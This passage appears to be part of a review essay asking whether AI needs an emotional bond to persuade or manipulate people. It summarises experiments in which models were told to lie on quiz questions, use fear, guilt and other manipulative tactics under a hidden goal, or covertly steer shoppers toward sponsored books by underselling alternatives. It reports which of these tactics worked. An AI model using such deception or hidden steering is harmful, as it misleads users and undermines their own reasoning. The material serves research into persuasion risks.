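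The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that tries to produce 20 facts about council tax in nine minutes probably runs out of true ones and starts making false claims.

It is hard to say whether the AI persuaded people or manipulated them, because it gave them both accurate evidence and false claims. Participants who changed their minds because of accurate evidence were persuaded in the ordinary sense. The experience of those who relied on the false claims resembles being tricked, but in most conditions nobody had asked the AI to deceive them. The experiments therefore refute the claim that persuasion requires a bond, but they are less direct evidence about manipulation. Experiments with deliberately deceptive AI are a better test of that.

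### Elections in three countries

Opinions about policy may be easier to change than votes, because many people have never thought much about a given policy. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change people's choice of candidate. They ran experiments around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

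*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the research, describes an experiment in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI. This increased support for the candidate the AI supported by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was smaller than those on policy opinions in the UK, but larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot initiative to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect reached double digits. This may be because Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, and few probably had equally settled views on psychedelics.

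Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. In Canada, people who had talked to the AI supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 points more likely to choose him than those who had talked to the AI supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. This difference combines the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so it overstates the effect of one conversation. Among people who talked to the pro-Carney AI, support for him rose by 5 points from before the conversation to after it.

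Some participants talked to a version of the AI that the researchers had told to avoid facts and evidence. The AI raised the share of people choosing Poilievre by 7.2 percentage points with facts, but by only 2.5 without them. Removing facts made no detectable difference to how many people the AI won over to Carney, or to either candidate in Poland. Facts are important to AI persuasion in some cases, but a chatbot can also change voting intentions without them. It is unclear what persuaded people in those conversations, but it might have been appeals to values, general assertions about the candidates, or the friendly tone.

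Vargiu and Nai also report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors of success of the 27 strategies the AI used. The AI used emotional appeals less often, and they were less persuasive. The researchers did not randomly assign the strategies, so the AI may have used emotional appeals mainly with people who were hard to convince.

These participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia summary, 2025). Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model suggests that this would cause some resistance, but any resistance was too weak to cancel the effect.

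### Whether conversation and tailoring help

A bond would presumably develop through conversation, so it matters whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared four approaches to persuasion in two experiments, each with about 1,800 Americans. One experiment was about immigration and the other about the role of teachers' political views in schools. In both, GPT-4 argued against the participant's existing view.

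Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message that GPT-4 had tailored to their personal characteristics and beliefs. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued directly. A fourth group had a six-turn conversation in which the AI used motivational interviewing, a method therapists use to help people find their own reasons to change. With this group, the AI asked questions and responded to what participants said, without offering new arguments.

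The approaches generally changed opinions by 2.5 to 4 points. Neither tailoring the message nor holding a conversation was clearly more effective than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective approach, and it had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. As with deep canvassing, an AI that mostly listened changed opinions less than one that argued for a position.

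Hackenburg and colleagues did find that a conversation was more persuasive than a single message. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by almost 3 points more. With the newer GPT-4.5, the message moved opinions by 6.9 points and the conversation by another 3.6. The conversations in Argyle and colleagues' experiments took a few minutes at most and used an older model, which may explain the difference between the studies. In a longer conversation, a better model can make more claims and answer more objections.

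Argyle and colleagues suggest that a bond could still matter, because using personal information about someone may help a human persuader by creating a bond between the two rather than by improving the argument. If so, a chatbot that merely inserts the information into its message would benefit little. Their experiments did not test this idea, but it would explain why tailoring has added so little to AI's persuasiveness.

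### AI against human persuaders

Harari worried that AI could imitate the influence of an intimate friend. If AI is much more persuasive than even expert humans when both talk to strangers, then it has sources of influence other than intimacy.

Earlier studies did not suggest that AI was more persuasive than humans. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant overall difference. The effect size was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, which is practically zero. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes an older meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, covering 121 experiments, that also found no difference for attitudes or behaviour, although AI was less effective at changing people's intentions.

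Results varied a lot between the studies that Hölbling and colleagues averaged. Their search ended in May 2025, and several of the studies used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 to write a single message. Finding that AI and humans were equally persuasive isn't evidence that AI needs a bond, because the human persuaders were generally strangers to the participants too.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested newer models against much better human persuaders. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In three of the experiments, the persuaders argued about UK policies, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

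| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

(The last row uses the AI's results from a separate experiment, so its two figures add up to a slightly higher total.)

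The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No individual human's estimated effect was higher than the AI's average.

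A further test suggests that the AI's lead over the coached debaters came from how many claims it could make. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted almost 90 percent of the variation in persuasive effect.

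The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did, and people could barely tell when their partner was wrong. The share of claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated with whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). This is troubling on Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account, in which the target of manipulation could not easily become aware of the influence, because people knew that someone was arguing with them but not which parts of the argument were false.

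### Real donations

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could persuade them to donate money. In this 2026 experiment, they recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking to a canvasser or to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

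Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. The AI persuaded more people to donate, and its donors also gave more. A pound is a small amount, and canvassers who had to type could not use their voices or facial expressions. Still, people made a real decision after about ten minutes with a partner they had never met.

The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. They asked participants to rate their partner on seven mechanisms that might lead people to give. These were stirring emotions, helping people plan how they would donate, describing them as the kind of person who gives, building up from smaller commitments, making them expect to regret not giving, informing them about the cause, and showing what their money would do. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all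 seven. The largest gaps were for planning (15 points), building commitment (12.6 points), and showing what the money would do (10.3 points).

So the AI also stirred emotions more than the canvassers did, although its instructions emphasised facts. A fact can also be an emotional appeal, such as how many children a pound helps to feed. But the ratings don't prove that the AI used all seven mechanisms. People who have just given money to charity may rate their partner highly on everything, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a general sense of having been convinced may have raised the scores.

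The effects mostly faded within months, though the AI still had a small effect on opinions. When the researchers contacted people again about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The humans' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

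### Rapport within minutes

Someone who thinks persuasion requires an emotional bond could argue that people in these experiments did respond to the AI as a partner. In the donation experiment, participants found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. On this view, ten minutes of conversation may be enough to form a bond, and people may be persuaded because of it.

The participants in these experiments could not have become attached to the AI, since none of them had the chance to turn to it for comfort on a bad day or to find out whether they would miss it. They may have felt some rapport with it, though, and that could have contributed to their change of opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down in 2026, people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood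 them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by 6 to 7 points. The researchers see the larger drop in the first set of ratings as support for the role of information. But since rapport fell too, the experiment can't show that it made no difference.

The single messages are better evidence because their readers have no conversation partner who could understand them or make them feel at ease. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o still had roughly two thirds of the effect of a whole conversation with the same model. Readers can feel some warmth toward the writer of a text, but if that counts as a bond, the definition is broad enough to include a voter's relationship with a leaflet.

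Rapport might explain part of the remaining third. So might the answers to objections, or the additional claims that fit into a longer exchange.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots that were told to build rapport, listen actively, acknowledge emotions and show vulnerability. In an experiment with 5,198 people, the chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. It was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher talking about his students, both immediately and five weeks later. In a second experiment, on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

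The attempt at rapport gave the chatbot no obvious advantage over the videos, which could not respond to the viewer. But Chen and colleagues did not test the same chatbot without the rapport instructions, and the videos contained different arguments. To measure what rapport adds, researchers have to vary it while keeping the rest of the conversation the same.

### Trust in chatbots generally

A participant who has never talked to this particular chatbot may have used ChatGPT every day for two years. If ChatGPT has usually given good answers, the participant has a reason to believe the next chatbot too. This trust could produce some of the persuasive effect that the intimacy argument attributes to affection.

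There is evidence that people's view of an AI affects how much it persuades them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics in three rounds of messages. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

But trust in chatbots is not necessary either. In the immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, the AI had the same effect whether it introduced itself to participants as an AI or as a human. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, likewise found that AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought their partner was human. Those participants could not have been relying on good experiences with chatbots.

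Mistakes may also damage general trust more than they damage an emotional bond. Someone who trusts ChatGPT because it has been right about tax forms and recipes will trust it less after a few bad mistakes, while an attached user might forgive them and keep listening. The single-session experiments don't measure that kind of loyalty, which could make a harmful AI more dangerous even if no individual message became more convincing.

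### Attention that researchers pay for

The most serious objection to applying these results outside the laboratory is that participants were paid to take part, whereas in everyday life a persuader first has to get people to listen. Chen and colleagues argue that most research on AI persuasion omits this step, and they tried to find out how hard it is.

Chen and colleagues placed advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a chatbot. One version, which offered people a dollar to do so, reached 8,253 people, but only 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the AI. The researchers assume that a conversation persuades about 5% of people in the longer term. On that assumption, the 73 conversations would have changed the minds of about four people.

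Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one person with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with $100 for conventional video advertising. The estimate is rough and depends on conversations working as well in everyday life as they do in a survey. There was also no obvious way to get millions of people to have the conversations, and the people who came through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the paid survey participants did.

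Researchers paid for participants' attention, which an emotional bond may provide outside the laboratory. Someone who talks to a companion every evening will already be listening if it brings up an election, without needing an advertisement or a payment, and will be there again the next day. This regular contact matters more because the effects of persuasion fade, and a companion can counter that by repeating its message every week. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and form parasocial relationships with them, but they did not test this.

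The objection shows that the experiments can't measure a bond's total contribution to influence, but not that influence requires a bond, because people also give chatbots their attention for other reasons. Participants in the UK experiments had to complete only two exchanges to receive their fee, yet they completed seven on average. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) also note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes to discuss politics. A voter who asks an assistant which party's plans would lower her rent is already giving it her attention, and she may only want an answer.

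## Experiments in which an unfamiliar AI deceives or steers people

A chatbot that changes a voter's mind by telling her something true and relevant has not manipulated her. The political experiments therefore leave open the narrower claim that AI might be able to inform strangers without a bond but still need one to trick or pressure them. There is some reason to expect this, since a listener can check an accurate argument even if she distrusts the speaker, but a lie works only if she believes it. Attempts to make her feel guilty also seem likely to have more force when they come from someone she cares about.

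To test whether an AI needs an emotional bond to manipulate people, researchers have to give it a goal that users don't know about, let it use unfair means, and see whether people who have just started using it still give in. In four recent studies, AI systems used fear and guilt, lied about facts or steered people's purchases.

### Fear, guilt and other tactics

Google DeepMind ran the broadest of these tests. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants talked to the AI model Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, investments or food supplements.

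Akbulut and colleagues also define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens people's reasoning, and they count an attempt even if it fails. They looked for eight tactics:

- appealing to guilt
- appealing to fear, by exaggerating or inventing dangers
- blaming or maligning an out-group
- making people doubt the information around them, such as the news
- making people doubt their own perception or memory
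- making false promises
- applying pressure to conform
- creating false urgency or scarcity

Appeals to guilt and fear are emotional. Maligning an out-group or inventing a deadline can also stir up feelings, though the definitions don't require it. None of the eight tactics relies on a bond. Pressure to conform comes closest, since people may want to fit in with someone they like, but it also covers the norms of strangers and of society. The list omits threats to withdraw friendship, which the Stanford Encyclopedia's list includes.

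Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then turned over cards with one-sided arguments. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them toward one side. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use the manipulative tactics. In the other half, they gave it the goal without the tactics and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.

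Afterwards, participants gave their view again. The table shows how many of those who started on the opposite side crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Topic | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investments | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

On policy and investments, both versions of the AI changed significantly more minds than the cards did, but the instruction to manipulate made no significant difference. On supplements, only the AI told to manipulate changed more minds than the cards. The cards were unusually persuasive on this topic, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from a focus group.

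A second AI model searched the policy conversations for the eight tactics. It found at least one in 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies when the researchers had told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when they hadn't. These rates are rough because the second model, though reliable on clear examples, agreed with human raters on only 57 percent of difficult ones.

More than tripling the number of manipulative replies therefore changed hardly any more minds about policy. One possible reason is that ordinary arguments did most of the persuading. Another is that some tactics helped while others backfired. People were less likely to change their view in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. None of the tactics was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

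These are only correlations, and Gemini may have started appealing to fear when a participant was already resisting. People may also resist a scare tactic because they recognise it more easily than a quiet suggestion that the news is unreliable, as Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model would predict.

The most informative comparison for the narrower claim is between the two versions of the AI. Both had a hidden goal, so a large difference between them would suggest that the unfair tactics themselves worked on strangers. The difference was large for supplements, where the instruction to manipulate raised the share of people who switched, from 41 percent to 55 percent. Among people who already leaned toward an investment, the instruction also raised the share who committed to it strongly, from 42 percent to 49 percent.

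Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tactics. Participants rated the manipulative version more knowledgeable about supplements, at 3.3 out of 5 compared with 2.8 for the other version. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions, which would have made it dull to talk to. The instruction to manipulate may also have made it livelier.

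Results also differed by country, mostly between India and the other two. For example, Indian participants were more willing to take action on policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their existing views on these topics. But the researchers combined the AI and card groups for these comparisons, so the differences don't show that AI manipulates one population more easily than another. They may reflect how readily people in each country sign petitions or use rating scales in general.

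### Lies about questions with a right answer

In Google DeepMind's experiments, unfair tactics are hard to separate from good arguments. Separating them is easier with quiz questions, because anyone who talks a person out of the right answer has misled them.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to a quiz of ten two-option questions. Of the 888 quiz takers, 180 worked alone, and the rest chatted during the quiz with a persuader, who was either another participant or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to promote either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

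People who worked alone answered 70.2 percent of the questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 82.4 percent when Claude promoted the right answer and fell to 55.1 percent when it promoted the wrong one. With paid human persuaders, the figures were 78.0 and 62.4 percent. Claude therefore lowered accuracy by about 15 points when it misled people, roughly twice as much as the human persuaders did.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, had a similar result. Accuracy fell from 75.3 percent among people who worked alone to 57.8 percent when the model promoted wrong answers. DeepSeek was better at misleading people than the humans in the first experiment were, but not significantly better at guiding them to the right answer.

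*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people keep following an AI that has already misled them. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool (the level falls).

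Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor". In most of the experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. On the first four questions, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others received no feedback.

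The table shows how many participants switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question. In the experiments behind the first two rows, people felt unsure about that question, and the AI's answer was right about half the time. In the experiment behind the last two rows, participants had answered correctly and were very confident, so the AI's answer was always wrong.

| Participants | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
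|---|---|---|
| Unsure, with feedback | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, no feedback | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and right, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and right, no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues estimate that in the experiment with feedback, about 40 percent of the unsure participants would have switched by chance, compared with only about 3 percent of the confident ones. The confident participants' results are therefore much stronger evidence of deception. Without feedback, almost half of the confident participants gave up a correct answer to follow an AI that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference between 38 and 48 percent is not statistically significant.

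In another experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants. On the last question, the advisor argued for a false answer. Although people had rated their confidence in their original answers at about 90 percent, GPT-5 persuaded 63 percent of them, and the human advisors persuaded 33 percent.

Deliberately leading people to a wrong answer fits the account of manipulation as trickery. It also fits the account of manipulation as hiding one's intentions, because participants didn't know which answer the AI had been told to promote. Participants in both studies were warned that the advice might not be helpful or correct, but this general warning didn't identify which claims were false.

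Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also had trouble working out why the AI was wrong. After four wrong answers and full feedback, they thought it about equally likely that the AI had made mistakes (5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7) and that somebody had told it to mislead them (5.9). Outside the laboratory, a user who mistakes deception for error might ask the same system to check its answer.

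### Whether people learn to distrust a deceptive AI

Claude's influence in the quiz declined over time, while the human persuaders' influence stayed about the same. On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed the human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point with each further question. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer.

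Quiz takers may have become warier of Claude after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. When someone remained at least 80 percent confident in the right answer although Claude had argued against it, they followed Claude less often afterwards (60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent before). Resisting a human persuader had no such effect. People may also have tired of Claude's style. Liu and colleagues had a newer AI model count repeated phrasings and rhetorical patterns, and it found many more in Claude's messages than in the human persuaders'.

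Jones and colleagues found much less learning of this kind. Without feedback, participants accepted false answers less often than true ones during the first four conversations, at least when they had felt sure of their own answer. But this did not make them more sceptical of the AI on the fifth question. They seem to have rejected individual claims without concluding that the AI was unreliable.

It is unclear why the two studies' results differ. Liu and colleagues paid people for correct answers, which may have made them more watchful. They also used different AI models and a quiz with twice as many questions. In both studies, however, people started out trusting an unfamiliar AI. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI usually starts high and is then lost. This is nearly the opposite of the idea that an AI must earn trust through a relationship before it can deceive anyone.

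### Steering shoppers

An AI can also steer people without lying much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as "sponsored", so sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

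Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest talked to a shopping assistant that ran on one of five leading AI models. In one version, the assistant showed sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. In another, the researchers told it to persuade people to pick the sponsored ones. Two more versions were also told to persuade people. One showed "Sponsored" labels and a warning, and the other had instructions to hide what it was doing.

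The researchers asked people whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the average share of the books each person identified that were sponsored, with people who noticed no bias scored as zero.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive assistant | 61.2% | 17.9% |
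| Persuasive assistant with labels and warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Subtle persuasive assistant | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The instruction to persuade more than doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels made only a small difference, which was not statistically significant. The researchers ran the labelled and subtle versions about two weeks after the others, so comparisons between these two groups are less reliable than comparisons within each group.

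The persuasive assistants praised the sponsored books and explained why they suited the user's tastes. But their success was most strongly associated with describing the other books flatly or adding caveats to them. The assistants rarely made outright false claims when praising books. Salvi and colleagues did not assign these tactics at random, so an assistant's choice of tactic may partly reflect which users were easier to persuade.

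The subtle assistant fits Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's account of manipulation well, because it was designed to hide its influence and only 14.6 percent of its users reported noticing any bias. The labelled assistant is a less clear case, because users knew it would promote some of the books. They could still have missed how it did so, since a label on one book doesn't show that the assistant has undersold the book next to it.

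Someone might object that human shop assistants also push certain products, and that nobody was worse off. Participants could exchange their book for a dollar, and only 30 to 39 percent kept the book in each version. People who had used a persuasive assistant kept theirs about as often as everyone else. After the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the persuasive versions, compared with 1.2 points for the search page. The large majority of those who had first kept their book still preferred it to the dollar. Influence can be manipulative even if its target is satisfied with the result, but these results make harm harder to show.

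### How much rapport was involved

None of the participants could have formed a lasting bond with the AI, since they met it in a single session. Some rapport was possible, however. Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-4.5 to "Try to build rapport over the course of the experiment," and the model could refer to earlier conversations with the same person. Their results for conversations therefore can't show that deception works without rapport.

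The same study includes a better test, in which some participants had no conversation and saw only one sentence from "the LLM Assistant" that named an answer as correct without giving a reason. Among people who received no feedback, 16 to 19 percent gave up a right answer for the false one in this message. They had been about 95 percent sure of their original answer, and only about 3 percent would have switched by chance. People can form almost no rapport with an AI from one sentence, so a plain lie from an unfamiliar AI can mislead some people without it.

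Conversations persuaded 42 percent of people across the experiment, while these hints persuaded 17 percent. Explanations, answers to objections and rapport could all have contributed to the difference. Despite its instructions, the AI seldom asked about people's lives or otherwise engaged with them personally. It did flatter people, and those it flattered in its first message were more likely to end up agreeing with it. The researchers did not vary the flattery at random, so they can't tell whether it caused the agreement.

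In the shopping experiment, a more enjoyable way of shopping did little by itself to sell sponsored books. People who used the chat assistants rated their experience higher than people who used the search page. Yet the neutral assistant, which did not try to persuade them, sold hardly any more sponsored books than the search page, and the difference was not significant. The persuasive assistants may still have seemed friendlier than the neutral one, particularly when they told users that a book was just right for them.

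In the quiz, Claude's lead over the human persuaders was largest on the first question, when the quiz taker and the AI had exchanged only a few messages. Rapport should have grown over the ten questions, but Claude's influence shrank. Rapport could still have had an effect, by making the decline smaller than it would otherwise have been.

In Google DeepMind's experiments, Gemini's effectiveness didn't closely match how much participants enjoyed the conversations either. People enjoyed talking to Gemini about policy slightly more than about investments, but Gemini had a larger advantage over the cards on investments. They enjoyed the conversations about supplements least, and Gemini was also least effective there. The topics differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only weak evidence about rapport.

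### Low stakes and severe harm

These experiments refute the general claim that AI needs an emotional bond to manipulate people. Many people will accept a lie about physics from an unfamiliar AI, or choose a book it steers them toward. But the experiments don't rule out that a bond is necessary for manipulation that causes people serious losses, because nobody in them could lose very much.

Participants in these experiments had little at stake. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers. The shoppers chose a book worth about $7 on average. Participants in Google DeepMind's experiments divided a hypothetical $1,000 between invented funds and could miss out on at most a small bonus. People also have little reason to defend their answer to a quiz question, such as one about a canoe in a swimming pool. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, changing such an answer doesn't embarrass people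 in front of their friends or upset their plans.

Google DeepMind's data offer some evidence that an AI influences people less when complying costs them money. On policy, about 40 percent of people who had talked to the manipulative AI agreed to sign a petition, compared with 34 percent of those who had read the cards, a statistically significant difference. The increase in donations, from 12 to 15 percent, was not statistically significant. The AI also did not make people significantly more likely to give up part of their bonus for a trial of a supplement.

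Investments were an exception. Of the people who had talked to the manipulative AI, 62 percent put some of a real bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52 percent of those who had seen the cards. But an investment offers a return, and people expected to lose at most half of a small bonus. The quiz also involved real money, and Claude still led people to wrong answers that reduced their pay. The effect can therefore occur when small sums are at stake, but these results are a poor guide to what would happen with someone's savings.

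The experiments could also understate the danger. Salvi and colleagues picked the books to promote at random, whereas a real advertiser would promote books that suited the customer. A real manipulator could choose vulnerable targets and keep trying for weeks. Akbulut and colleagues did not test AI in companionship, romance or mental health, where a bond would be most likely to matter.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes a new "exploratory" threshold for manipulation in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which tracks dangerous capabilities in the company's most capable models. The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically change beliefs and behaviors" in direct interactions with people, in ways that could lead to severe harm. This wording doesn't require an emotional bond. King also describes harmful manipulation as exploiting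 "emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities", which could include a user's attachment, but also fear or haste.

The threshold is about severe harm, which researchers can't ethically cause in an experiment. King says Google is looking for ethical ways to test higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Even those tests will have to stop well short of letting an AI persuade someone to give up their savings, so evidence about losses that large has to come from real cases.

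## Experiments that vary warmth and rapport in one conversation

In the experiments described so far, the AI was polite and attentive as well as knowledgeable, so it is hard to say how much its pleasantness contributed. To find out, researchers have to make one version of an AI friendlier than another and keep everything else the same. Such experiments have mostly found that the friendlier version changes opinions no more than the plain one, with one partial exception. Friendliness has clearer effects on how people feel about the AI and, more worryingly, on what the AI tells them.

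### Greetings, praise and emojis

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the UK to make a decision about Harborview, an invented city with worsening floods. The city was considering StormShield, a system of flood barriers that adjust automatically. Experts had recommended a budget that set money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants said whether they approved this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant and answered both questions again.

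The assistant's undisclosed task was to argue that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers had written its arguments in advance, and it used the same ones with everybody. It did not openly disagree with the experts or tell people what to decide.

The versions differed only in style. The warm version began by praising the question (e.g. "Great question") and added emojis to its answers. The tailored version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and told the participant it was doing so. A third version did both, and a fourth did neither. Nobody could have had an opinion about Harborview beforehand, and the arguments contained no factual claims, so no version could be more persuasive by giving better information.

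The plainest version was the most persuasive. The table shows how much less the other versions reduced people's confidence in the experts, in points on the 100-point scale.

| | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (baseline) | 7 points less |
| Warm | 7 points less | 4 points less |

The warm and tailored version was about 4 points less persuasive than the plain one, a gap small enough to be due to chance. If the two penalties had added up, the gap would have been about 14 points. Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's job suit a chatty assistant but clash with a neutral tone.

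However, the researchers could not detect any effect of warmth or tailoring on participants' decisions, perhaps because a shift of a few points in confidence is rarely enough to change a decision. In every group, 54 to 60 percent of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. Only 9.5 percent of those who had first rejected it approved it afterward.

The friendly assistant may have been less persuasive because the plain version seemed cold but competent. According to the warmth and competence model, that impression should help in a task that calls for accuracy, such as judging a flood budget. Consistent with this, people who trusted the assistant's competence more moved further from the experts, while those with more emotional trust in it (feeling comfortable relying on it) moved less. But the two kinds of trust usually went together, so this finding is about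 the balance between them. Participants also rated their trust only after deciding. And neither warmth nor tailoring significantly changed either kind of trust, so trust can't explain the drop in persuasion.

Another possibility is that praise made people suspect a sales pitch. There is some evidence that such suspicion reduces persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for one side. The same chatbot persuaded people less when the survey platform disclosed the chatbot's intent to persuade them. A cheerful greeting is a much weaker hint than a disclosure, though, and Yazan and colleagues didn't ask participants whether they found the assistant manipulative.

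The penalties are also uncertain. The experiment was only large enough to reliably detect penalties about a third larger than the ones it found. Warmth and tailoring made the answers easier to read, and tailoring made them about 21 words longer. Once the researchers adjusted for length and readability, neither penalty was statistically significant. It is therefore safer to conclude that the greetings and emojis didn't help than that they did harm.

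### Why emojis are a weak stand-in for a bond

This result should not reassure anyone who worries about AI companions, because the experiment did not increase emotional trust, the feeling through which a bond would presumably work. Participants noticed that the warm assistant was warmer, but they did not feel more emotional trust in it.

The contrast between the versions was also limited, because participants rated even the neutral ones slightly above the midpoint for warmth. Emojis may have disadvantages too, since Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which emoticons made people seem less competent in formal settings but no warmer.

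A friend's warmth also responds to what one has just said, while the assistant praised every question. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) defines warmth in nearly the opposite way. Its instructions for making a chatbot's replies warmer ban emojis and most greetings, and call for empathy with the user's particular situation, reassurance, and a style suited to a trusted friend. Even these replies would be only part of a bond, which also needs time and a reason to seek comfort. The budget of an imaginary city gives people little reason to seek it.

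### How quickly people feel close to an AI

Sharing personal experiences works better than emojis. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested such sharing on 492 students in Germany. For about 15 minutes, each student and an unfamiliar partner answered the same series of questions and read each other's answers. Some pairs answered small-talk questions, and others answered more personal ones, such as what their most treasured memory was.

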